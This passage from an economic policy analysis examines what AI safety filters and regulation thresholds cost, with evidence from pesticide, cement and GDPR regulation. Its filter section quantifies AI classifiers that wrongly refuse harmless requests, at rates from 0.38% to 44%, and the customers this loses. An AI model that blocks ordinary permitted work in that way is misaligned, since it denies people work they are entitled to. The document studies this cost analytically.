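A filter that refuses harmless requests can lose customers. Suppose one wrongful refusal in 100 makes a customer leave, and each lost customer would have brought in $100 of future margin. Each wrongful refusal then costs $1 on average. If all the extra refusals in Anthropic's 2025 test were wrongful, they would cost $3,800 per million exchanges. At the later rate of 0.05%, they would cost $500.

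The filter's computing could cost less than that. If serving a million exchanges costs $8,000, the 2025 filters would have added about $1,900 and the newer ones would add about $80. A developer that compared filters only by their computing cost would overlook most of the expense.

The refusal rate also depends on how much a rule forbids. The 0.38% figure came from filters that covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, the filters wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. At $1 per refusal, that would cost $17,400 per million exchanges, more than the $14,000 those exchanges would bring in at Opus 5.5 prices. Their early prototype, tuned to block as much as possible, refused about 44% of traffic, and no company could sell a general assistant that refused so often.

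Wrongful refusals affect some developers more than others. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in such refusals for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. A startup that sells an assistant to chemists could therefore lose a much larger share of its customers than the developer of a general chatbot with the same filter. Technical limits can add refusals too. The *Persona Guardrail* system rejects 2.1% of prompts because they are too long for it to check.

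### Building a filter or buying one

Most measurements so far leave out the cost of building and testing the filter. Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000 to outside testers who tried to break their prototype, and Anthropic paid another $55,000 in prizes after a public trial. Neither amount includes pay for the researchers who built the system. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a research project on filters for agents, used about $80,000 of computing and API access. The training and test data for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weight filter, contain 1.26 million examples in 46 languages.

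A filter also needs updating. Anthropic found new weaknesses in its first system and published a redesigned one within a year, after testers had spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. Probes reduce the cost of each use but add a fixed cost for each model, because a probe reads the internal calculations of one model and a developer has to train a new probe for each new model. This added cost matters most to a developer with many small models.

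Suppose a good filter costs $2 million a year to build, test and update, and $20 per million exchanges to run. A firm could instead buy the ready-made filter for $218 per million exchanges. The table compares these costs with revenue of $14,000 per million exchanges.

| Exchanges a year | Own filter, cost per million | Share of revenue | Bought filter, cost per million | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
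| 10 million | $200,020 | 1,429% | $218 | 1.6% |
| 1 billion | $2,020 | 14% | $218 | 1.6% |
| 100 billion | $40 | 0.3% | $218 | 1.6% |

If every developer had to build its own filter, the smallest would pay 5,000 times as much per exchange as the largest, even though running the filter costs both the same per exchange. Buying a filter replaces the $2 million fixed cost with a price per use that the smallest developer can afford, so it pays only about five times as much per exchange as the largest. The largest still has an advantage because building is cheaper than buying above about 10 billion exchanges a year.

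A firm that buys a filter still has some fixed costs. It has to write a policy, connect the filter to its product and check that it works there. If this work costs $50,000 a year, the developer with 10 million exchanges would spend over a third of its $140,000 revenue on it. The advantage of buying therefore depends on whether a regulator accepts the supplier's test results or makes each customer repeat the tests.

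Several filters are free to download, including Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. HaloGuard 1.0 comes in two sizes, which wrongly flag 4.3% and 3.5% of harmless prompts on public tests. Those tests include many borderline prompts, so the rates should be lower in ordinary use, but a company would have to measure them on its own traffic. HaloGuard 1.0 checks only users' messages, so a firm that must also filter the model's answers needs another tool.

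Free filters may not be good enough for the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its open-weight filter, and that the filter can be slow and expensive to run. Companies could narrow the gap by developing safety tools together. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes ROOST, a $27 million nonprofit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox founded to build such tools for smaller platforms.

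### What falling prices do to the burden

If the price of an AI service falls faster than the cost of safeguarding it, the safeguard takes up a growing share of the price. If the share is now *s*, the price falls by a factor of *g* each year and the safeguard's cost falls by a factor of *h*, then

share after *t* years = *s* × (*g*/*h*)^*t*

In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that *g* is about 13. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill falls by this factor each year. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and less than fivefold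 a year after two years.

This measures the cost of a result rather than the price per token. If a newer model reaches the same score with a tenth of the tokens, a filter priced per token also costs a tenth as much per question. The filter's cost rises relative to the model's only to the extent that the model's price per token falls.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall by a factor of five to ten each year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that posted prices per token, adjusted for quality, fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. It did not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task fell.

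| Yearly change | Share now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and safeguard cost both fall 13-fold | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Price falls 13-fold, safeguard cost halves | 1% | 6.5% | 42% |
| Price falls 40%, safeguard cost stays the same | 1% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

Zhu's results also suggest which developers would be affected most. The price of a model already on sale fell only about 7% a year, and the average price of the models on offer rose slightly. Nearly all of the fall in quality-adjusted prices came from better models arriving at similar prices. A frontier developer that keeps releasing better models can therefore charge about as much per token as before, and the cost of its filter stays a steady share of that price. A firm that sells last year's capability has to compete with newer models that do the same work for less, and if that capability is dangerous enough to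 need a filter, the firm still needs one as the price falls.

Filters have also become cheaper quickly. Cunningham and colleagues' final system uses about a twenty-ninth as much computing as the earlier design, enough to more than keep up with a 13-fold fall in price over a year. But developers can't repeat that saving for long, because the probe already uses almost no computing and only about one exchange in 18 goes on to the second classifier. The cost of filtering will now depend mainly on how fast the second classifier gets cheaper.

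The cost of human review is harder to reduce. In the earlier example, review cost $1,000 per million exchanges, about 7% of their price. If the price fell 13-fold and reviewers' pay stayed the same, review would cost 93% of the new price. A firm charging that price would have to send fewer cases to people or let software decide most of them, which it could do only if the law allowed it.

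## Thresholds that decide which developers are covered

A *coverage threshold* is the level of compute, revenue or spending above which a rule applies. Crossing it by even a small amount takes a developer from paying nothing to paying the full fixed cost. Lawmakers decide which developers face the costs described so far by choosing what to measure and where to set the threshold.

### The step at the line

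Suppose a law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and costs each of them $10 million a year. One developer keeps 40 cents of every extra dollar of revenue after paying the cost of serving its customers, and has $150 million a year in other fixed costs.

| Revenue | Profit before compliance | Compliance cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $480 million | $42 million | 0 | $42 million |
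| $500 million | $50 million | 0 | $50 million |
| $501 million | $50.4 million | $10 million | $40.4 million |
| $525 million | $60 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| $600 million | $90 million | $10 million | $80 million |

Growing from $500 million to $501 million in revenue lowers the developer's profit by $9.6 million, and profit doesn't recover until revenue reaches $525 million. The width of this revenue range is the compliance cost divided by the margin on each extra dollar. Here it is $25 million, or 5% of the threshold. At the same margin, a duty that costs $500,000 and starts at $5 million of revenue produces a range of $1.25 million, or 25% of the threshold. A low threshold can therefore be a bigger obstacle to growth even when the duty costs much less.

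A developer whose revenue doubles every year grows from $500 million to $525 million in under four weeks, so it has little reason to stay below the threshold. A developer growing 5% a year would spend a full year earning less than it did before crossing the threshold, and might prefer to turn business away.

Lawmakers can replace one large step in compliance costs with several smaller ones. They could require work costing $2 million above $100 million of revenue, another $3 million above $500 million and another $5 million above $2 billion. Crossing a threshold would then leave a developer with less profit only until its revenue was 5%, 1.5% or 0.6% above that threshold, respectively. However, developers with $100 million to $500 million of revenue would now have compliance costs too.

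### The case for lighter duties

Economists call lighter duties for smaller firms *tiering*. Brock and Evans argue for it in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985). A uniform fixed cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue, and the rule often prevents less harm at small firms. If an audit costs $10 million and prevents 2 cents of harm for every dollar of revenue, it is worth requiring only from firms with revenue above $500 million. This assumes that harm grows with sales, which is roughly true of harm from bad advice but may not be true of harm from a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

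*Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2019) accounts for firms that enter the market or change size because of the rule. Exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly because the exemption draws business towards them. Kaplow finds that the incentive for firms to shrink to escape a rule can be too weak as well as too strong, so society does not always lose when a firm does this.

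The more effective a rule is, the more harm the public suffers when small firms are exempt from it. A firm might make the same profit from selling 150 units under the rule as from selling 100 units while exempt. If each unit does $1 of harm under the rule and $2 without it, staying small enough to be exempt raises the total harm from $150 to $200. If each unit does only $1.20 of harm without the rule, staying small lowers the total from $150 to $120.

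### Firms that stop at 49 workers

The best-known evidence that firms stay below legal size thresholds comes from France, where many labour laws, such as the requirement to set up a works council, apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*. They found 416 manufacturing firms with 49 employees and only 160 with 50, whereas without the laws the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases.

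They estimated from the bulge below the threshold and the gap above it that the laws act like a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss at 3.4% of GDP if wages adjust only partly and 0.9% if wages can fall freely. Workers lost the most, and small firms gained.

The count of firms is strong evidence that size limits change behaviour, but the estimated losses depend on the economic model and on the French labour market. AI developers also face different choices, because limiting revenue means giving up income, while slightly shrinking a training run sacrifices little. A developer that planned to use 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP could stay under a 10²⁶ threshold by using about 5% less, which would hardly affect the model. Bunching is therefore more likely at compute thresholds than at revenue thresholds, but outsiders can't count the models on each side because developers usually keep their training compute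 secret.

### Where the lines stand

| Rule | Model test | Company test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10²³ FLOP, as a guideline | None |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| California, New York and Illinois, basic duties | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | None |
| California, New York and Illinois, full duties | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million |
| Anthropic's framework | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion |

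In the EU, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning usually takes so little compute that few companies doing it would reach that level.

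California's test counts a developer's revenue from the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid coverage by moving its models into a subsidiary. Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million before passing SB 53. They also removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, so changing the threshold now requires another law. New York's legislature first passed a bill with a threshold of $100 million in spending on training compute, but the state later adopted California's revenue test.

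The three tiers in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, also depend on a developer's size. Rep. Scott Franklin, a sponsor, presented the bill as aimed at a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Size can also be measured by number of users. One threshold in a draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball is an average of 25 million monthly users in the United States over a year, counting the users of companies under common control together.

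### What each test catches

Compute is a rough guide to how dangerous a model might be, and revenue is a rough guide to how much a company can pay. Training cost could be a compromise between them, but it is hard to define. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) give the example of a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on another model's reasoning. The final training run probably cost less than $1,000. Including all of Meta's and DeepSeek's related research would bring the figure closer to $1 billion, so the training cost can vary a millionfold depending on what a regulator counts.

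They also estimate that experiments, data work and failed attempts before the final run account for up to 90% of the cost of developing a model. If a law counted all these costs, a $100 million threshold could cover a developer whose final run cost only $10 million.

A threshold based on a company's total research spending avoids some of these problems. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to base frontier regulation on the company, for example on its yearly spending on AI research or computing. A regulator would not have to divide the cost of one model among several developers, and a company couldn't get below the threshold by shrinking a single training run. A company could still label some research as ordinary product work, so the law would need accounting rules.

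Five hypothetical developers show how much the choice of threshold matters. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million. The first three developers in the table each spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and the other two spend far less.

| Developer | 10²⁵ FLOP alone | $100 million training run | $500 million revenue alone | California's full duties | Anthropic's framework |
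|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab: 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $20 billion revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Efficient lab: 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $10 billion revenue | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rich startup: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, no revenue | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Small startup: 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $50 million revenue | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Retailer: 10²⁴ FLOP, $10 billion revenue | No | No | Yes | No | No |

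A law that joins two tests with "and" covers fewer developers than one that joins them with "or", because a developer must meet both. California uses "and", so its full duties don't apply to the efficient lab, which used too little compute, or the rich startup, which has no sales. Under Anthropic's framework, a model must pass the compute test, but the company can qualify through either revenue or research spending. The framework therefore covers the rich startup but not the small one or the retailer.

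### Revenue thresholds and small firms with dangerous models

Appenzeller and Perault work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and would benefit if those startups were exempt. Their main argument is that large and small companies both spend heavily to build competitive models, so a test based on development can't distinguish between them. A company with high revenue has already succeeded and can hire lawyers and auditors. Companies also know their revenue, whereas several developers may have contributed to one model's training.

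This is a good argument about who can afford a fixed cost, and the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws reflects it. Under that threshold, a duty that costs $10 million can never exceed 2% of a covered developer's revenue. But Appenzeller and Perault also point to much higher thresholds as possible models, including a Texas proposal at $100 billion of revenue, which would have exempted both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. Appenzeller and Perault criticise a Colorado proposal at $5 million because it would cover many startups.

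Revenue is a poor indicator of what a model can do. A developer can train a dangerous model before it has sold anything, and thieves could steal the weights at that stage. A test based on last year's sales adds more delay. If a startup's revenue rose from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, it would not count as a large developer in California until 2028. A newcomer that rose as fast as xAI did could reach the frontier before it legally counted as large.

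When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it defended the exemptions partly by arguing that startups and smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models. That remains plausible for companies with little money, since they can't pay for much research. It is less plausible for a startup that has raised billions, and it becomes less plausible for all companies as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

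### A fixed line while costs fall

A compute threshold is a fixed number of operations, but those operations get cheaper as chips improve. Better training methods also let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. The table assumes that the price of computing falls 30% a year and that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold.

| Years from now | Cost of training at 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute for a capability that now needs 10²⁶ | Cost of that capability |
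|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $14 million | 10²⁶ FLOP | $139 million |
| 1 | $10 million | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $24 million |
| 2 | $7 million | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $4 million |

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would cover cheaper training runs each year, so it could reach smaller companies. Within two years, models with the capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would also fall below it. Raising the threshold would spare small companies but miss even more capable models, while lowering it would catch more of those models but cover more small companies. A company-size test eases this conflict because lawmakers can lower the compute threshold without covering every small developer that crosses it.

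An early version of California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP and also models expected to perform as well as one trained at that level in 2024, as *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains. The second criterion would have accounted for better algorithms that let developers reach the same performance with less compute. But developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it, whereas a compute threshold only requires them to count operations.

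The outlook has changed since *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed government approval of frontier models. Developers would have needed permission to train any model above a large compute threshold. The paper expected few models to qualify because dangerous capabilities required large investments, but it acknowledged that a compute threshold might be a poor way to filter out safe models and recommended research on better filters. At the time, no model had passed the 10²⁶ FLOP reporting line in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The paper forecast that if trends held, a developer would spend $1 billion to train a single model by 2027.

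That forecast looks about right for the largest runs. A 10²⁷ FLOP run would cost about $1.4 billion at the price assumed above, though newer chips could make it cheaper. But a developer doesn't always need a run that large to reach the frontier. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). At the same price, each model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost under $140 million to train, not counting earlier research.

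backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish's figures include post-training. A commenter there points out that the word "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. The disclosure still shows a gap in the three state laws, which require no report on a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic publishes such reports voluntarily, but a competitor with an equally efficient model could choose not to.

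### The dispute over 10²⁵ FLOP

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, and EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports the argument that leading models now use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that well-funded labs could absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms and independent developers.

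Sacks is right about how a fixed cost affects small firms, and a law whose only test was a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would cover some of them. Many startups could afford a training run of that size, which costs $14 million. But the hundredfold gap overstates how far the threshold is below the frontier, because some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

The bill's effect on startups depends mainly on whether it keeps the company-size test in Anthropic's framework, and the evidence suggests that it does. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, called it a translation of those ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic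 Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). McCandlish's December post again described the 10²⁵ threshold as one for large developers. These statements are weaker evidence than the bill's own definitions would be, and Cimino added that the draft leaves out some of what Anthropic wants.

If the bill includes the test, a startup with $50 million in revenue and $80 million in research spending would be exempt from the main duties however much compute it used. It could still be covered "eventually", since its revenue would pass $500 million in a little over three years if it doubled every year, but by then the startup could afford a $10 million duty. A lab with no revenue could be covered because of its research budget, and the same duty would cost at most 1% of that budget. Sacks's objection is stronger if the bill lacks the test or also places basic duties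 on smaller developers.

McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and so has more models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. That efficiency claim is uncertain, since Anthropic can't see its competitors' training data. But if Anthropic had kept its models below 10²⁶ to escape the rules, it would be unlikely to ask for a threshold ten times lower. 凤凰网 also reports McCandlish's view that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

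Safety advocates criticized the draft from the other side. One of their complaints was about a different kind of threshold, how much harm must be at stake before the government can block a model. The draft requires a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), so its terms may change.

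The company-size test could also leave some frontier developers uncovered. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, finds that the draft would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Those laws require even a developer with $300 million in revenue to publish basic facts about a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and to report serious incidents. If a federal law replaced them and covered only large companies, that developer might have no such duties.

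### How lighter scrutiny helps newcomers

An exemption can save a newcomer money and also reduce the data it needs to compete. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024), by Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, models a market in which a company's reputation suffers if its AI falls short of a safety standard, and newcomers face a looser standard than the incumbent. The paper represents training as linear regression, which is much simpler than training a language model, with separate objectives for performance and safety. When the two conflict, the incumbent gives up some performance to meet its stricter standard, and extra data can't fully make up for the loss. A newcomer can therefore match the incumbent's performance with much less data.

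The effect could be large. In an invented example, a model's error is *n*^(−1/4), where *n* is the number of training examples in millions, and the strict standard adds 0.1 to the error. An incumbent that must meet the standard and has a trillion examples gets an error of about 0.13. A newcomer exempt from the standard reaches the same error with about 3.3 billion examples, roughly 300 times fewer.

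Jagadeesan and colleagues study reputation, but a legal exemption could work in the same way if the law's safety duties made models less useful, for example by limiting what they may do. Exempt developers would have a reason to build less safe models, and more developers could enter partly because of this. Suppose exempt models cause five times as much harm per exchange as regulated ones. If an exemption raises exempt models' share of exchanges from 5% to 10%, total harm rises by about 17%. The effect would be smaller for a duty that costs money without making the model less useful, such as publishing a safety framework, because exempting small developers from it makes entry cheaper without giving them a reason to build less safe models.

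## What happened to small firms when other industries were regulated

When governments imposed large fixed costs on other industries, small firms and newcomers usually suffered more than large ones. The best evidence concerns products that never reached the market. It is harder to show that regulation closed existing businesses, because other things often changed around the same time. In one market, concentration jumped after a new law, but most of the increase had disappeared seven months later.

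### Pesticides and the cost of testing each product

Before an American company can sell a new pesticide, it has to test the chemical's effects on health and the environment and register it with the government. The tests cost about the same however much of the product farmers buy, so they resemble an audit that an AI developer pays for with each model.

In *Regulation and Firm Size, Foreign-Based Company Market Presence, Merger Choice*, Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo (1994) studied how research and regulatory costs affected the number of American pesticide companies and the market share of foreign ones. They used two-stage least squares, a statistical method for estimating the effect of one thing on another when each may influence the other. Higher costs affected small innovative companies more than large ones and encouraged foreign companies to expand in the US market. The companies that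 stayed in the industry had higher margins and lower costs from regulatory penalties than those that left. They also did much more business abroad, and a company that sells a chemical in many countries can spread its development cost over more sales.

*Innovation and Regulation in the Pesticide Industry*, by the same economists, estimates that a 10% increase in regulatory costs, or about $1.5 million per pesticide, led to 5% fewer new pesticides. Regulation therefore cost about $15 million per pesticide. In the earlier example of an AI developer, the number of model releases was inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per release, so a 10% higher cost would mean 4.7% fewer releases. Pesticide companies responded more strongly than that, since their 5% drop came from a rise of less than 10% in the total cost of a new pesticide.

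Pesticide regulation hurt small markets the most. If tests cost $15 million and a pesticide for a crop would earn the company $1 million a year for ten years, the company won't develop it. Chemical companies abandoned some minor crops. But regulation also encouraged them to develop products with fewer toxic side effects, so counting only the lost pesticides overstates the harm to the public.

The 1994 study's main weakness is that its central finding combines research costs with regulatory costs. The industry's stage of growth and demand from farmers also affected the number of innovative companies, and a maturing industry can lose firms without any new regulation.

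### Cement and the cost of entering a market

In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. Officials usually estimate the cost of such a law by asking engineers what equipment and work it requires, which leaves out the plants that companies decide not to build. In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, Ryan (2012) tried to include those plants in an estimate of what the amendments cost in the market for Portland cement, the ordinary kind used in concrete.

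In Ryan's model, each cement company repeatedly decides whether to enter a market, leave it or change its capacity, allowing for what its competitors will probably do. Ryan first estimates from the companies' actual behaviour how these decisions depended on market conditions, then works out what costs would have made that behaviour profitable. If companies enter less often than they once did under similar conditions, the estimated cost of entry is higher.

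Ryan found that the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments significantly raised the sunk cost of entering the cement industry. This cost buyers and sellers of cement between $810 million and $3.2 billion, not counting any benefit from cleaner air. An analysis that ignored entry would have missed the harm to consumers and got the effect on existing producers backwards. Suppose an existing plant pays $1 million a year to comply, but the rule keeps out a competitor that would have cut its profit by $3 million a year. Counting only compliance costs would show a $1 million loss, although the plant is $2 million better off.

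This supports the theory that established firms can gain from a fixed cost even though they pay it too. But Ryan inferred the cost of entry from behaviour, so anything else that discouraged new plants after 1990 and wasn't accounted for in the model, such as a change in expected demand, could look like a cost of regulation.

### A third of the apps on Google's store

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018 and imposed several kinds of cost on app developers. Some had to appoint a data protection officer, which is a per-company cost, and many had to update the privacy information for each app. Answering users who ask to see or delete their data costs more as the number of users grows. The law also restricted targeted advertising, which reduced some developers' revenue per user.

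*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019, checking their availability each quarter. The number available fell by about 32% within a year, from 2.8 million at the end of 2017. Exits from the store had averaged about 100,000 a quarter but reached 600,000 in the quarter when GDPR took effect. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one.

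The study has no control group. Apps made outside the EU also had to comply if they had European users, and disappeared about as often. Over the following year, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the store, compared with 37.7% to 50% of apps from six other countries, including India and Japan. The GDPR may have affected developers everywhere, or something else may have been removing apps.

Google may have removed many of the apps that disappeared from its Play Store around the time the GDPR took effect. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google was clearing out old and low-quality apps for the first time in the store's ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. The number of apps on Apple's store stayed constant that spring and then fell by about a tenth, much as it had been falling before.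 Europe also accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law drove out a third of the apps.

Janßen and colleagues anticipate the objection that Google's policy changes caused the spike in exits, and reply that those changes came well before or well after it. They add that the apps that left had received fewer updates, and that apps asking for sensitive data left about twice as often as others. The GDPR could explain both patterns, but so could a purge by Google of outdated apps and apps that broke its privacy rules. Only Google has the removal records that could separate the two causes, so a third is better read as an upper limit on the exits that the GDPR caused than as an estimate.

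### The apps that nobody launched

The evidence on new apps is stronger, because launches also fell on Apple's store, which a purge by Google can't explain. Until the middle of 2017, developers launched about 200,000 apps a quarter on each of Google's and Apple's stores. By late 2018, the number had fallen by half on both.

The fall in new apps was hard to measure because Janßen and colleagues found apps through Google's suggestions of similar ones, and this method caught only 44% of new apps in their first quarter on sale. Many recent apps were therefore missing from the data for the same period in which the law might have reduced their number. To correct for this, the researchers compared apps discovered at the same age, such as those found within three months of launch.

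| Measure | Change after the GDPR |
|---|---|
| New apps | −47.2% |
| New apps that reached 10,000 installations | −43.7% |
| New apps that reached 100,000 installations | −40.0% |
| Use of new apps, relative to the number of Android users | −45.3% |

The existing apps that left were mostly unpopular. They made up a third of all apps but had only about 3.3% of the market. The apps that never launched would have been much closer to average. Suppose that 1,000 apps would have launched without the law and 50 of them would have reached 100,000 installations. With the law, 528 launch and 30 succeed, a success rate of 5.7%. The 472 missing apps would have included 20 successes, a somewhat lower rate of 4.2%. Neither the developers who gave up nor those who went ahead could tell in advance which apps would become popular.

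A rule can do more harm by preventing successful products from appearing later than by closing existing firms, whose products may have had few users. A regulator that looks only at closures would miss this loss. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the smaller number of new apps would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by 32%. That estimate depends on a model of how readily people replace one app with another, and its main version assumes that the missing apps were a random selection.

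Launches may also have fallen because a market with millions of apps was running out of easy ideas. The fall began before the law took effect. The study attributes this to developers preparing for the law, which is plausible because it had passed in 2016. But the 47% figure compares launches before and after the law, so it can't rule out the other explanation.

### Websites that kept Google and dropped others

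Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, store videos or count visitors. Under the GDPR, a website can be liable for sharing personal data with these vendors. Each extra vendor adds some legal risk, so websites have a reason to keep only the ones they value most.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 popular websites throughout 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France. A week after the GDPR took effect, the average site had dropped about two of its 14.5 vendors, with about three quarters of the decline occurring within a couple of days of the deadline. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, counting each link between a website and a vendor as a sale.

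| Type of vendor | Vendors per site, after 1 week | Vendors per site, after 27 weeks | Concentration, after 1 week | Concentration, after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −14.4% | +0.3% | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24.1% | −6.3% | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +5.0% | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | −1.6% | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | −3.2% | +3.8% | −3.6% |

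The index for all vendors rose from 146 to 171, equivalent to going from 68 equal competitors to 58, so the market stayed far from monopoly. The largest companies still gained a clear advantage. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and another advertising vendor, and dropped only one of them, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Concentration among vendors other than Google and Facebook fell slightly.

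Concentration had returned to its old level by the end of the year, except in advertising. Websites may have stopped worrying about the law, so this doesn't show that markets recover from fixed costs within months. European regulators criticised the industry but didn't issue major fines over these practices until December 2020. They had paid most attention to advertising, the one large category where both effects lasted. The number of vendors per site had also been growing for years before 2018, and the study has no clean control group to show what would have happened without the law. Johnson and colleagues therefore put more weight on the first week than on the later recovery.

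Small vendors lost business in this case mainly because of costs that fell on their customers. The same could happen in AI if a law requires application builders to check and document every model they use. If each check costs $20,000, a builder that uses five suppliers pays $100,000 and has a reason to keep only one or two. A small developer could lose those customers even if the law exempts the developer itself.

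Johnson and colleagues also found that websites with a small share of European visitors dropped more vendors than those with a large share. They suggest this is because GDPR fines depend on worldwide revenue, so they can exceed what a company earns in Europe. Fines under the AI Act can also exceed a company's European revenue.

### A cost per unit that was higher for small firms

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) found that the GDPR's cost per unit of data was about twice as high for small firms. In theory, a per-use cost takes a similar share of revenue from large and small firms that charge the same price.

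A study of the GDPR used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than if they had followed the American trend. The researchers then estimated how much more expensive data must have become to make firms shift from data towards computing as much as they did. Changes in cloud prices explained part of the shift, and the researchers attributed the rest to the GDPR in their model.

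On average, the law had the same effect as a 22% rise in the price of data. The rise was 28.6% for the smallest fifth of firms, 27%, 23% and 19% for the next three fifths, and 14% for the largest. Large firms probably have better systems and staff for handling each request or protecting each file. A small AI developer could be at a similar disadvantage if it pays more to filter each exchange than a competitor with an efficient filter.

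The estimate reflects what firms believed as well as what they paid. A small firm that overestimated its risk of a fine would have deleted more data, which the model would count as a higher cost. About 15% of the firm-level estimates were negative, mostly because of statistical noise, so the averages are more reliable than the figure for any one firm.

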